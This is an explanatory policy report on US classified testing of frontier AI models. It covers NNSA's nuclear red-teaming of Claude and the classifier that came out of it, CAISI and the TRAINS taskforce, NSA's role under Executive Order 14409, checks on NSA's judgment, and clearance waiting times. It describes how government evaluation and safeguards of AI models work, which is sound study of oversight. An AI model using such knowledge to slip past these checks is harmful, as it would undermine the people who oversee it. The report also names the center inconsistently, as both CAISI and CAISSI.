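Khlaaf's premise is also hard for a company to check on its own. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which may include leaked documents or accurate guesses that an uncleared employee would not recognize as sensitive. Someone who knows the secrets has to question the model to find out whether it has absorbed any. This seems to be the best reason for having run the test, even if the model turned out to have absorbed none.

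A third reply is that the classifier is meant to identify people who seem to be trying to develop a weapon, and they are worth noticing even when Claude's answer is useless.

More recent evidence from chemistry partly supports both sides. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards. Expert testers rated the model's help with chemical weapons at or near specialist level in a few areas, such as following standard procedures and correcting known faults. But they also reported that the model struggled to generate approaches beyond the published ones and could not solve some problems of scaling up. That is roughly what one would expect from Khlaaf's argument. The results are also worrying, because specialist-level help is dangerous even when it draws only on published material. Anthropic went further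 in biology, judging that the model could probably speed up the work of well-funded expert teams on new weapons.

Nuclear weapons differ from both because the main barrier is getting plutonium or enriched uranium, which no chatbot can supply. Even with extensive design information from a model, most would-be builders still couldn't make a weapon, though the information could help a state or group that already had the material.

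Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the public claim. The findings are secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether NNSA found a serious danger that Anthropic fixed or found that the model couldn't produce anything dangerous. Anthropic gets the same favorable publicity either way. The objection is weaker as a reason not to test, because without a test the government would have been guessing too.

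### The four steps and how long they took

The case suggests an order of work that an agency could follow for other secret subjects:

1. Bring a copy of the model onto a system approved for the secrets.
2. Have cleared experts test it there.
3. Write down what the developer needs to know in a form it may receive.
4. Let the developer build a safeguard, and have the experts check it with test material that both sides may see.

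About 18 months passed between the formal partnership and the announcement of the classifier. Testing began after two months and went on for about a year before NNSA and Anthropic started work on safeguards. This was their first attempt, and a second ought to be faster. Even so, 18 months is far longer than the 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government.

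Anthropic considered the relationship between a security agency and a private company a harder problem than the technology, which is plausible given that the technical part was a text classifier and a few hundred prompts. The third step seems most likely to cause trouble elsewhere. A cleared tester can find a problem in an afternoon, but an uncleared developer can't use the finding until someone with the authority to release a version of it does so. An agency could save time by drafting the shareable list during the tests rather than afterward.

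The classifier can remain useful after a model is replaced, because it labels conversations and can in principle work with any model. A test score for Claude 3 Sonnet is little help in judging a model released two years later. The classifier still needs maintenance, since a more capable model may be able to help with tasks that NNSA's experts left off the list because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did them very poorly.

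### Later models, other developers and the dispute with the Pentagon

When Axios reported the pilot in November 2024, it was unclear whether such partnerships would continue under the incoming Trump administration. This one did, at least at first, and the classifier appeared seven months into President Trump's term. Anthropic repeated its description of the partnership almost word for word in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

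Both cards describe a continuing partnership to evaluate Anthropic's models, but neither confirms that NNSA tested the specific model it covers. The Opus 4.6 card covers ten biology evaluations but does not show whether anyone in the government had asked that model a nuclear question.

Anthropic has since shifted its emphasis away from nuclear weapons. The Opus 4.6 card set its weapons thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, while the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sets them only for chemical and biological weapons. The new classifiers described in the later card cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and attempts to copy or develop advanced AI. The nuclear classifier may well be running as before, since the new safeguards were additions to existing ones.

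Other developers have been slow to follow publicly. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. In January 2026 the Forum mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard, alongside removing certain information from models, but did not name any other company that had adopted Anthropic's. It also said there was substantial uncertainty about which measures were needed and which industry should take them. A developer copying the whole process would need NNSA's cooperation as well as Anthropic's method. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for classified testing of their models, but those agreements came through a different agency from NNSA.

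Whether the partnership survived Anthropic's conflicts with the US government in 2026 is less clear. In June, officials ordered the company to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. They returned on July 1. A longer dispute began when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. On August 28, a federal judge in Northern California found the label to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Pentagon stood by the label, though Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described some disagreement within the administration about the company. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington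 upheld the label, with one judge dissenting, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

None of this shows what happened at NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department, not the Pentagon. The Energy Department could have its own reasons to keep testing a model that the military refuses to buy, since a foreign government or terrorist group might use Claude regardless. But the testing is voluntary and depends on Anthropic continuing to supply models and on officials being willing to work with the company. The Opus 4.6 card appears to be the last public confirmation of the partnership, and it came out months before the export order and the court rulings.

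## Which US bodies can run classified AI tests

NNSA could test Claude because the agency already had the nuclear secrets, the cleared experts and access to a Top Secret cloud. Few other US agencies are in that position. The National Security Agency (NSA) has the people and secure systems for cyber tests. CAISI has agreements with developers but seems to rely on other agencies for classified work. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) mostly gives advice.

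| Body | What it tests | Known cleared staff and secure space | What it borrows | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, in unclassified tests | None confirmed | Experts, and probably classified systems | Number of cleared staff; any classified tests |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Joint tests on these subjects and nuclear risks | None of its own | Everything, from its members | Which tests it has run, and at what level |
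| NSA and its AI Security Center | Cyber risks | A large workforce and classified systems at Fort Meade | Models, from developers | The benchmark, the threshold and the models tested |
| DHS | No known classified model tests of its own | None described for AI testing | Not known | Its part in other agencies' tests |

Agencies rarely publish how many cleared staff a unit has or where its secure rooms are, so CAISI or DHS may have more capacity for classified tests than outsiders can confirm.

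### The division of labor in 2024

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, was issued on October 24, 2024. It put CAISI in charge of voluntary unclassified testing of models before their release and assigned classified testing to the agencies that held the relevant secrets.

Biden assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA and gave its AI Security Center 120 days to develop a rapid test of how much a model could speed up attacks on computer networks.

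The Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, received responsibility for all nuclear-related AI testing, both classified and unclassified. NNSA's pilot with Claude was already under way, and Biden wanted to make such work a routine service. NNSA was to develop automated tests, a system for experts to question models, and legal and technical arrangements for quickly moving a company's model onto government computers. It would also test some models after fine-tuning, extra training that can bring out abilities the ordinary version does not show. NNSA was to complete the first evaluation within 30 days of the model's arrival at the right classification level.

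Plans for chemical and biological testing were the least settled. The Energy Department, DHS and CAISI had 210 days to write a plan for classified evaluations, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project with the necessary experts and facilities. Biden also asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. A government team that asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous may be doing defensive research, but a foreign government that cannot see the test must rely on the team's own account of its purpose.

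Other agencies had to send CAISSI their test results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information, and CAISSI was supposed to be the main channel for telling a developer that the government had found something dangerous. Although it led only unclassified tests, it needed at least a few people with clearances to read the classified results.

The first of these deadlines fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the first day of his second term but left the memorandum in force for another 16 months. It is unclear how many of its deadlines the agencies met.

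### CAISSI's agreements and the count of 40 evaluations

CAISI has no power to demand a model, so its access depends on agreements with developers. According to a March slide presentation by NIST (2026), memoranda of understanding with leading AI companies and other partners give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, provide for sharing results confidentially, and allow it to try to break a model's safeguards without violating the terms of service.

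The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added, or at least made public, a provision for testing in classified environments. NIST said that they built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions. The earlier agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear whether those two companies accepted the same terms on classified testing.

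An agreement of this kind covers only the developer's part, and the government still has to provide an authorized system and cleared testers. NIST did not name a system, a classification level or an agency to run the tests. A company could have signed in May without any of its models ever being put on a classified computer.

In the same announcement, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That figure covers its model evaluations in general, both before and after release, though some reports have wrongly described it as a count of classified tests. NIST gave the figure on the day it announced the new agreements, so the work had presumably taken place under older ones. Some of the evaluations may have involved classified information, but it is also possible that none did.

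### CAISSI's money and leadership

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026. At an assumed $250,000 a year per employee for pay, benefits and overheads, that would fund 40 people and leave nothing for computers or secure rooms. A center of that size can run good unclassified tests, particularly when developers supply the models. It would struggle to maintain its own classified computing system for the largest models, and the system might sit idle between tests.

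Frequent leadership changes make longer projects harder. In April 2026, CAISSI's new director lost the job within days, according to ABC News. The next director, apparently Chris Fall, whom NIST named in May, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also the center's acting director. Building a cleared team takes sustained requests for staff, money and space, which a temporary leader with a second job is poorly placed to make.

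The White House has meanwhile strengthened its ties to CAISSI. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been reporting informally to a White House office.

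The move could help or hurt CAISSI's classified work. It might bring the center's technical knowledge into classified decisions, because Kratsios and Cairncross both advise on which models count as covered frontier models. Some people also expect that being closer to the president could bring the center more money. But the center is small and would lose three senior people, and their advice in the White House would not give it a secure room or an approved server.

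A bill in Congress would establish CAISSI in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

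After committee approval, the bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, it only authorizes spending, and Congress must provide the money separately. The limit on experts may matter as much as the budget for classified work, because a center that can hire only a few specialists will struggle to keep separate cleared teams for cyber, chemistry and biology.

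### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI borrows the resources it lacks mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST announced the taskforce in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* in November 2024, a month after Biden's memorandum. The founding members were the Defense Department, including NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, DHS, and the National Institutes of Health. The ten laboratories included the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

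The members lend experts, equipment and other resources. Together they develop test methods and run risk assessments and red-teaming exercises on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. CAISI also uses the group to share findings with the parts of government that can act on them.

This arrangement makes sense for a small center because CAISI does not need its own nerve agent specialist if a national laboratory will lend one who is already cleared. The taskforce also lets agencies compare methods. Otherwise, a cyber specialist at NSA and a weapons scientist at the Energy Department might each spend time solving the same technical problem.

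But the need-to-know rule still applies between members. An Energy Department scientist with a Q clearance needs approval for NSA's compartments, and an NSA analyst needs approval for Restricted Data. One agency would therefore probably have to host a joint classified test and arrange access for the others. Each agency also decides when it can spare its experts, so they may be unavailable if a new model arrives unexpectedly.

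The taskforce's current status is unclear. NIST tied its creation to Biden's memorandum, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. NIST's descriptions of the group as active and expanding date from the month before. Agencies can still cooperate without the memorandum, but they are no longer instructed to send CAISSI their test results within 30 days.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 sets out a process for testing cyber capabilities. The agencies had 60 days to create the process.

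1. The Treasury Department, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.
2. Officials set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
3. NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
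4. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
5. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners."
6. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves.

The second and third steps overlap in the text. The three agencies are to "determine the threshold," and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to NSA's director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold, while Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the director as deciding which models meet it. The two readings are compatible, and NSA makes the final decision under either one.

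The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on June 30 and to the public a month later, the government can have it from May 31. If engineers need ten days to move the model onto a classified system, 20 days remain for testing. Under Biden's memorandum, this transfer time did not count against NNSA's 30 days, which began only once it had the model at the right classification level.

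An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that nothing should get in the way. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying new models. This benefits the companies considerably and may be why they take part at all. However, the lost 60 days would have been valuable for classified testing, because NNSA needed about two months just to start testing after its partnership with Anthropic began.

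The order expressly creates no licensing system. A company may decline to hand over its model but cannot stop NSA from assessing it. Christopher Koopman, who runs the policy group Abundance Institute, wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no duties to the label, but a company might worry that other officials would treat it as a reason to restrict a model by other means.

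### The unpublished framework

The White House said in August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The framework is apparently unclassified, unlike the benchmark and threshold, but officials refused to publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

People briefed on the document described parts of it to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The document covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. The companies that attended the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

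These security rules protect the developer's model as well as the government's secrets. A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards. But a company data center could be secure enough for a commercial model without being a SCIF, and testers would not be allowed to enter classified questions there.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. Testers then evaluate the product that people will use, but the developer has the least time to act on any serious finding.

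Excluding open models is harder to defend on security grounds. NSA does not need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, but by then nobody can recall it. A test before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones. The administration may have wanted to avoid discouraging American companies from publishing open models, but under the reported definition, an open model could match a covered one in cyber ability and still fall outside the program.

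### NSPM-11 and the end of the 2024 arrangement

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum. Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption.

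NSPM-11 is mainly about how military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI systems, and much of its testing is meant to show that those systems are reliable and secure. It does not contain a new version of Biden's division of labor, and its public text does not assign anyone to test whether a member of the public could use a commercial model to build a weapon.

| Subject | Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Public documents of June 2026 |
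|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests of new models | CAISSI leads | No leader named |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA's AI Security Center | NSA, Treasury and CISA build the benchmark; NSA's director decides |
| Nuclear tests | Energy Department, mainly NNSA | No specific assignment |
| Classified chemical and biological tests | Energy Department, DHS and CAISSI make a plan | No specific assignment |

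An agency can continue testing under its general powers. CAISI still works under the Commerce Secretary's directions, and NNSA remains responsible for nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, which might assign some of the missing subjects.

The memorandum gave NSA several new tasks. NSA's director and the Pentagon had until early October 2026 to submit, together with the Director of National Intelligence, standard methods for testing AI used in national security, "at appropriate classification levels." The director also helps plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. NSA's AI Security Center is to form partnerships with companies to protect their technology from theft. The partnerships may include joint red-teaming and help with vetting company staff. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department.

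NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies, but agencies can keep testing arrangements under a waiver of up to a year. The government could therefore continue testing a model after canceling other contracts with its developer.

### Why the work moved toward NSA

Biden's memorandum made NSA one of several bodies running classified tests, each on its own subject. After the two documents of June 2026, NSA was the only one with a detailed public assignment, partly because priorities had changed. Anthropic's Mythos had shown that spring that a model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, so cyber risk seemed more urgent than nuclear or biological risk. NSA was the obvious agency to deal with it.

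NSA also has practical advantages that CAISSI could not acquire quickly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at NSA's headquarters compound in Fort Meade, Maryland, and that some of their best tools are highly classified. Their ordinary work is secret, so many of the specialists NSA would assign to a test presumably already have the necessary clearances. They also know which attacks work against real networks, so if CAISSI finds that a model can break into a practice network, NSA can judge whether the method is new to professional attackers.

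VandeHei goes further and calls NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models. That is plausible for hacking and codebreaking but wrong for nuclear weapons, since NNSA's experts red-teamed Claude. Nothing suggests that NSA could grade an answer about growing a pathogen.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google recently told NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this research, though it is unclear whether all of them did. CAISI could receive the warning, but judging how close the companies were to a usable attack requires expertise in codebreaking, which is NSA's specialty.

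VandeHei also reports that NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." The article does not name the models or the officials, so outsiders cannot check this. If it is accurate, the program is less voluntary in practice than the order's ban on licensing suggests.

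Officials have said little about NSA's capacity to run classified tests. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models." Defense One points out that Kosiba did not name the companies involved or confirm that any had supplied an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government system or testing the defenses of a classified network. Only some of these arrangements would let NSA's staff ask a model classified questions.

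NSA also depends on its suppliers. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the export control dispute in June. A copy on NSA's own computers might have kept working, depending on the terms, but access to a service run by the company can end suddenly.

The order also provides no clear new funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and doesn't specify what resources the benchmark needs or which organization should do the technical work. NSA can absorb the cost more easily than a center with $10 million, but testing commercial models would take its cyber specialists away from their other work.

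In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and VandeHei thinks this role almost certainly influenced the choice. The administration may have had other reasons, but the appointment ties AI policy more closely to the intelligence agencies.

### Checks on NSA's judgment

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmark overrates a model because of a badly designed task, the developer may never learn why its product received the label. A dangerous model could also miss the review because the benchmark underrates it.

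NSA has a further interest in the outcome because it uses these models itself. The New York Times reported, according to Defense One, that the agency has been trying out a version of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This experience probably makes its testers better, but it may also make the agency more interested in getting a powerful model early than in telling the public how dangerous the model is.

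The Federation proposes that independent research centers check the evaluation standards. It suggests organizations that the government already funds, including MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

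This seems a good use of existing cleared staff, but a second assessor that examined every model could use up much of the 30 days. It could instead check the benchmark for bad tasks before any model arrived and later review a sample of past decisions, without delaying a release. These centers also work for the Defense Department, which includes NSA, so they would be independent of the developers but only partly independent of the government.

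CAISSI could have been another check on NSA's testing, since it has its own test methods and the order gives NIST a consulting role. Its position is weaker than it was in 2024. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter asking about reports that CAISSI had been told to stop publishing its findings. Without published results from CAISSI, outsiders would have nothing to compare with NSA's secret ones.

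### Homeland Security and the missing chemical and biological tests

One of DHS's two roles is cyber defense, which it handles through CISA. CISA helps build the classified benchmark, and its director advises the NSA director on the determination. CISA is also responsible for helping other agencies, local governments, rural hospitals, small banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It knows how attacks affect ordinary organizations, which is useful in choosing a threshold. A moderately capable model might seriously threaten a rural hospital but not a military network.

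DHS's other role concerned chemical and biological weapons. Under Biden's memorandum, DHS was to support classified tests that another agency ran. It would supply information about threats, advise on whether a proposed test was feasible and help interpret the results. The Energy Department would provide the facilities. Details of DHS's cleared staff and secure space for this work are not public, and neither is any resulting plan for classified evaluations.

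That assignment ended with the memorandum, and Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. A developer with a model that might help people make biological weapons can still go to CAISI for an unclassified test. The national laboratories probably have the best facilities for a classified test if the result is worrying, but no public document now makes any agency responsible for running one.

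## How long US security clearances take

An agency that does classified AI testing needs people who are cleared to read the test questions, and clearing new people takes months. In 2026, employees of defense contractors waited about eight months on average for a first Top Secret clearance and six and a half months for a first Secret clearance. Other official figures for the same year are much lower, mainly because they leave out the slowest cases or count only the background investigation.

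### The steps and who performs them

An employer or agency must first sponsor the applicant for work that requires a clearance. The official waiting time starts when the agency begins collecting the applicant's information, so published figures exclude the time spent winning a contract, creating a post and recruiting someone for it.

The table shows the later steps for a contractor's employee. The averages, which DCSA presented in September 2026 according to ClearanceJobs, include all cases.

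| Step | Who performs it | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation (forms and fingerprints) | The applicant and the employer's security office, then DCSA | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | DCSA | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication (the decision) | DCSA | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | | 243 days | 197 days |
| Approval for SCI, if needed | The agency responsible for the material | Not counted | Not counted |
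| Polygraph, if required | The agency that requires it | Not counted | Not counted |

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. From April to June 2026, the third quarter of the government's fiscal year, 2.9% of cases were returned because of problems such as missing fingerprints, and correcting each one took an average of 12.5 days. The figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of reforming the process. Averaged over all applicants, these corrections add less than half a day.

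DCSA carries out 95% of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony to Congress. The CIA, the FBI, the State Department and NSA can do some or all of their own. NSA may therefore be able to recruit people for cyber tests of AI models without waiting for DCSA, though its own process is not necessarily quicker.

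An adjudicator then reads the investigators' report and decides under national guidelines whether to grant the clearance. If the report raises a concern, the adjudicator considers how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether it could expose them to blackmail. Sandia National Laboratories explains to its applicants that the Energy Department must grant the clearance if there is no information of concern.

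Perry Russell-Hunter, the director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told a public meeting of an advisory committee of agencies and contractors in March 2026 that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably (NISPPAC, 2026). The process may still screen out more than 2% of candidates, because some presumably withdraw or never apply, and employers often do their own checks first. Contractors' employees can contest a proposed denial before it takes effect. In one year, Russell-Hunter's office reviewed 1,024 statements of the reasons for such denials and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong.

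Approval for SCI takes further steps. The employer nominates the person, the responsible agency approves the nomination, and someone briefs the person on the rules, a step officials call indoctrination. Contractors complained in March that the military services had made no progress for over a year on letting companies do more of this themselves. An Air Force pilot program had cut the time by 60–80% and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work, according to NISPPAC's minutes (2026). The savings suggest that the wait after a clearance can be expensive, although the minutes do not give its length in days.

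Some intelligence agencies, including the CIA and NSA, also require a polygraph. ClearanceJobs lists polygraph backlogs as one reason real waits exceed the published averages, but does not say how long the backlogs are.

### Why the official figures disagree

A contractor hiring a chemist to grade a model's answers to Top Secret questions could ask three officials how long the clearance will take and get three different answers, all from 2026 statistics.

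| Answer | What it measures | Whose cases | Share of cases | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 days | Investigation only | DCSA's "High Risk" cases, which include Top Secret | All | April–June 2026 |
| 148 days | Initiation to decision | People in national security positions across the government | Fastest 90% | January–March 2026 |
| 243 days | Initiation to decision | Defense contractors' staff | All | Presented in September 2026, probably for April–June |

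The chemist should plan for the last figure, which covers the whole process for contractors' staff and includes the slow cases. It is still an average, and it leaves out SCI approval.

The practice of reporting only the fastest 90% dates from a 2004 law. The council began to include all cases in the April–June quarter of 2026 and published both figures for investigations, so the average for the slowest tenth can be calculated. High Risk investigations averaged 82 days across all cases and 67 days for the fastest 90%. If the slowest tenth averaged *x* days, then 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × *x* = 82, so *x* is about 217 days. An applicant with a complicated history could spend seven months in the investigation alone. For Moderate Risk cases, which include Secret clearances, the same calculation gives about 129 days for the slowest tenth, compared with 49 for the fastest 90%.

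The change of method also makes it hard to tell whether contractors are waiting longer. In October–December 2025, the fastest 90% of their Top Secret cases took 227 days, and Secret ones took 156. The later totals of 243 and 197 days are higher, but they include the slowest cases. Within the Top Secret totals, investigation time fell from 140 days to 97 even though the new figure includes the slowest cases, so investigations must have become faster. Adjudication time rose from 68 days to 126, and part of that rise is probably a real slowdown.

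DCSA had finished old investigations faster than its adjudicators could decide the cases. By February 21, 2026, about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret contractor cases were waiting for a decision, roughly twice as many as at the end of September 2025. DCSA expected a significant improvement in the next quarter. The September averages do not show one, but the queue may still have shrunk, because old cases raise the average only once DCSA completes them.

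In December 2025, GAO reported that more than 60% of the fiscal 2024 data it had reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence uses this government-wide data to oversee the clearance process. Czyz nevertheless describes a clear rise in waiting times up to early 2025. The fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases took an average of 127 days in late 2022 and 206 days in January–March 2025, against a goal of 114. The wait was still 205 days at the end of 2025 and then fell to 148. The council's target for these cases is now 75 days.

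Even figures from the same body for the same quarter can differ. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 days for High Risk investigations and 40 for Moderate Risk ones in April–June. The main report gives 67 and 49, although both use the fastest 90% of investigations. The council's target for High Risk investigations is 60 days, so someone may have copied the target instead of the result.

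### Why the backlog grew in 2026

DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the April–June quarter, reversing a long decline. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) had put the total at about 117,000, down 56% since January 2025, and DCSA was aiming for about 80,000 by the end of September 2026.

Part of the increase came from people who already had clearances. The government used to reinvestigate them every few years but now runs automated checks of records such as arrests, an approach called continuous vetting. An investigator has to follow up any alert that needs more than a quick review, and these cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the April–June quarter. The additional 18,000 cases are about a third of the total rise since January.

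The rest seems to have come mostly from new demand. The military and other agencies asked for more investigations to fill essential jobs, hire seasonal staff and upgrade posts to a higher level. Demand from contractors also rose from February.

The council's main report shows only 121,000 pending cases for the quarter. The council does not explain the difference of about 31,000, but it is close to the number of alert cases, so the lower figure may exclude them.

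Applicants may not have felt the full effect of the backlog yet. Average times cover only finished cases, so someone who applied in June 2026 will appear in later statistics. Investigations were still getting faster when the backlog grew, but the council warned that they could slow in the coming quarters.

Officials hope that automation will help. By mid-2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies were using a service that automates the decision in simple cases. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted a DCSA official who said the agency was trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that it would then bring to a human. The headline's claim can apply only to parts of the process, because investigations that quarter still averaged 57 days for Moderate Risk cases and 82 for High Risk ones. The Pentagon originally expected to complete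 the main computer system for vetting in 2019 and now plans to finish development in fiscal 2027.

### Q and L clearances are faster

The Energy Department clears its contractors faster than DCSA clears defense contractors. The department's latest figures, which it gave to NISPPAC in March, cover October–December 2025. It reports them under "Top Secret" and "Secret", the investigation levels used for Q and L clearances. The table compares these figures with DCSA's for the same quarter. Both sets cover the fastest 90% of initial cases.

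| Step | Energy, Q | Defense, Top Secret | Energy, L | Defense, Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 4 days | 19 days | 6 days | 19 days |
| Investigation | 108 days | 140 days | 71 days | 71 days |
| Adjudication | 29 days | 68 days | 16 days | 66 days |
| Total | 141 days | 227 days | 93 days | 156 days |

Investigations for L and Secret clearances took equally long, so the entire 63-day difference came from the paperwork and the decision. For Q clearances, the Energy Department's faster decisions account for 39 of the 86 days saved. The department may be faster partly because it handles fewer cases. It reported 2,741 Q decisions and 410 L decisions for the quarter.

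The advantage at the start may be smaller than it looks. An Energy Department official confirmed at the meeting that the department starts counting after the applicant's form has gone through the electronic system, so the four days may not include the time spent filling in the form.

These times are fairly typical for the Energy Department. Its quarterly averages in fiscal 2024 were 144–174 days for Top Secret cases and 82–98 days for Secret ones, according to ClearanceJobs. Waits may have shortened since December 2025, because DCSA's investigations have become faster and the department makes its own clearance decisions. But the published figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

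Resolving a problem that arises after someone is cleared can take much longer. The department reinvestigates someone with a Q clearance only if it cannot otherwise resolve an alert or something the person has reported. It completed 44 such cases in the quarter, and the fastest 90% took about 353 days. If a laboratory had only two or three people who understood both warheads and language models, it could lose one of them for about a year if it had to suspend that person's access during the reinvestigation.

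### Which shortcuts open classified material

Agencies have several ways to put someone to work sooner, but not all of them lead to classified work.

| Shortcut | Published wait | Access to classified material |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary determination | 24 days for High Risk posts and 11 for Moderate Risk ones, April–June 2026 | No |
| Interim clearance | None in the council's reports | Yes, with limits |
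| Acceptance of an existing clearance | Up to 2 days within the Defense Department, April–June 2026 | Yes, for people with a need to know and any special approvals |

A preliminary determination lets a person start a job after checks of the form, fingerprints and the most useful records, while the full investigation continues. About 80% of workers in the vetting process can start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although only about half of agencies supplied data. That share also includes many people who will never need a clearance. The numbers jumped in 2026 partly because the Agriculture Department tripled its lowest-level cases. An AI specialist at CAISSI could write unclassified tests while waiting but could not read questions classified Secret.

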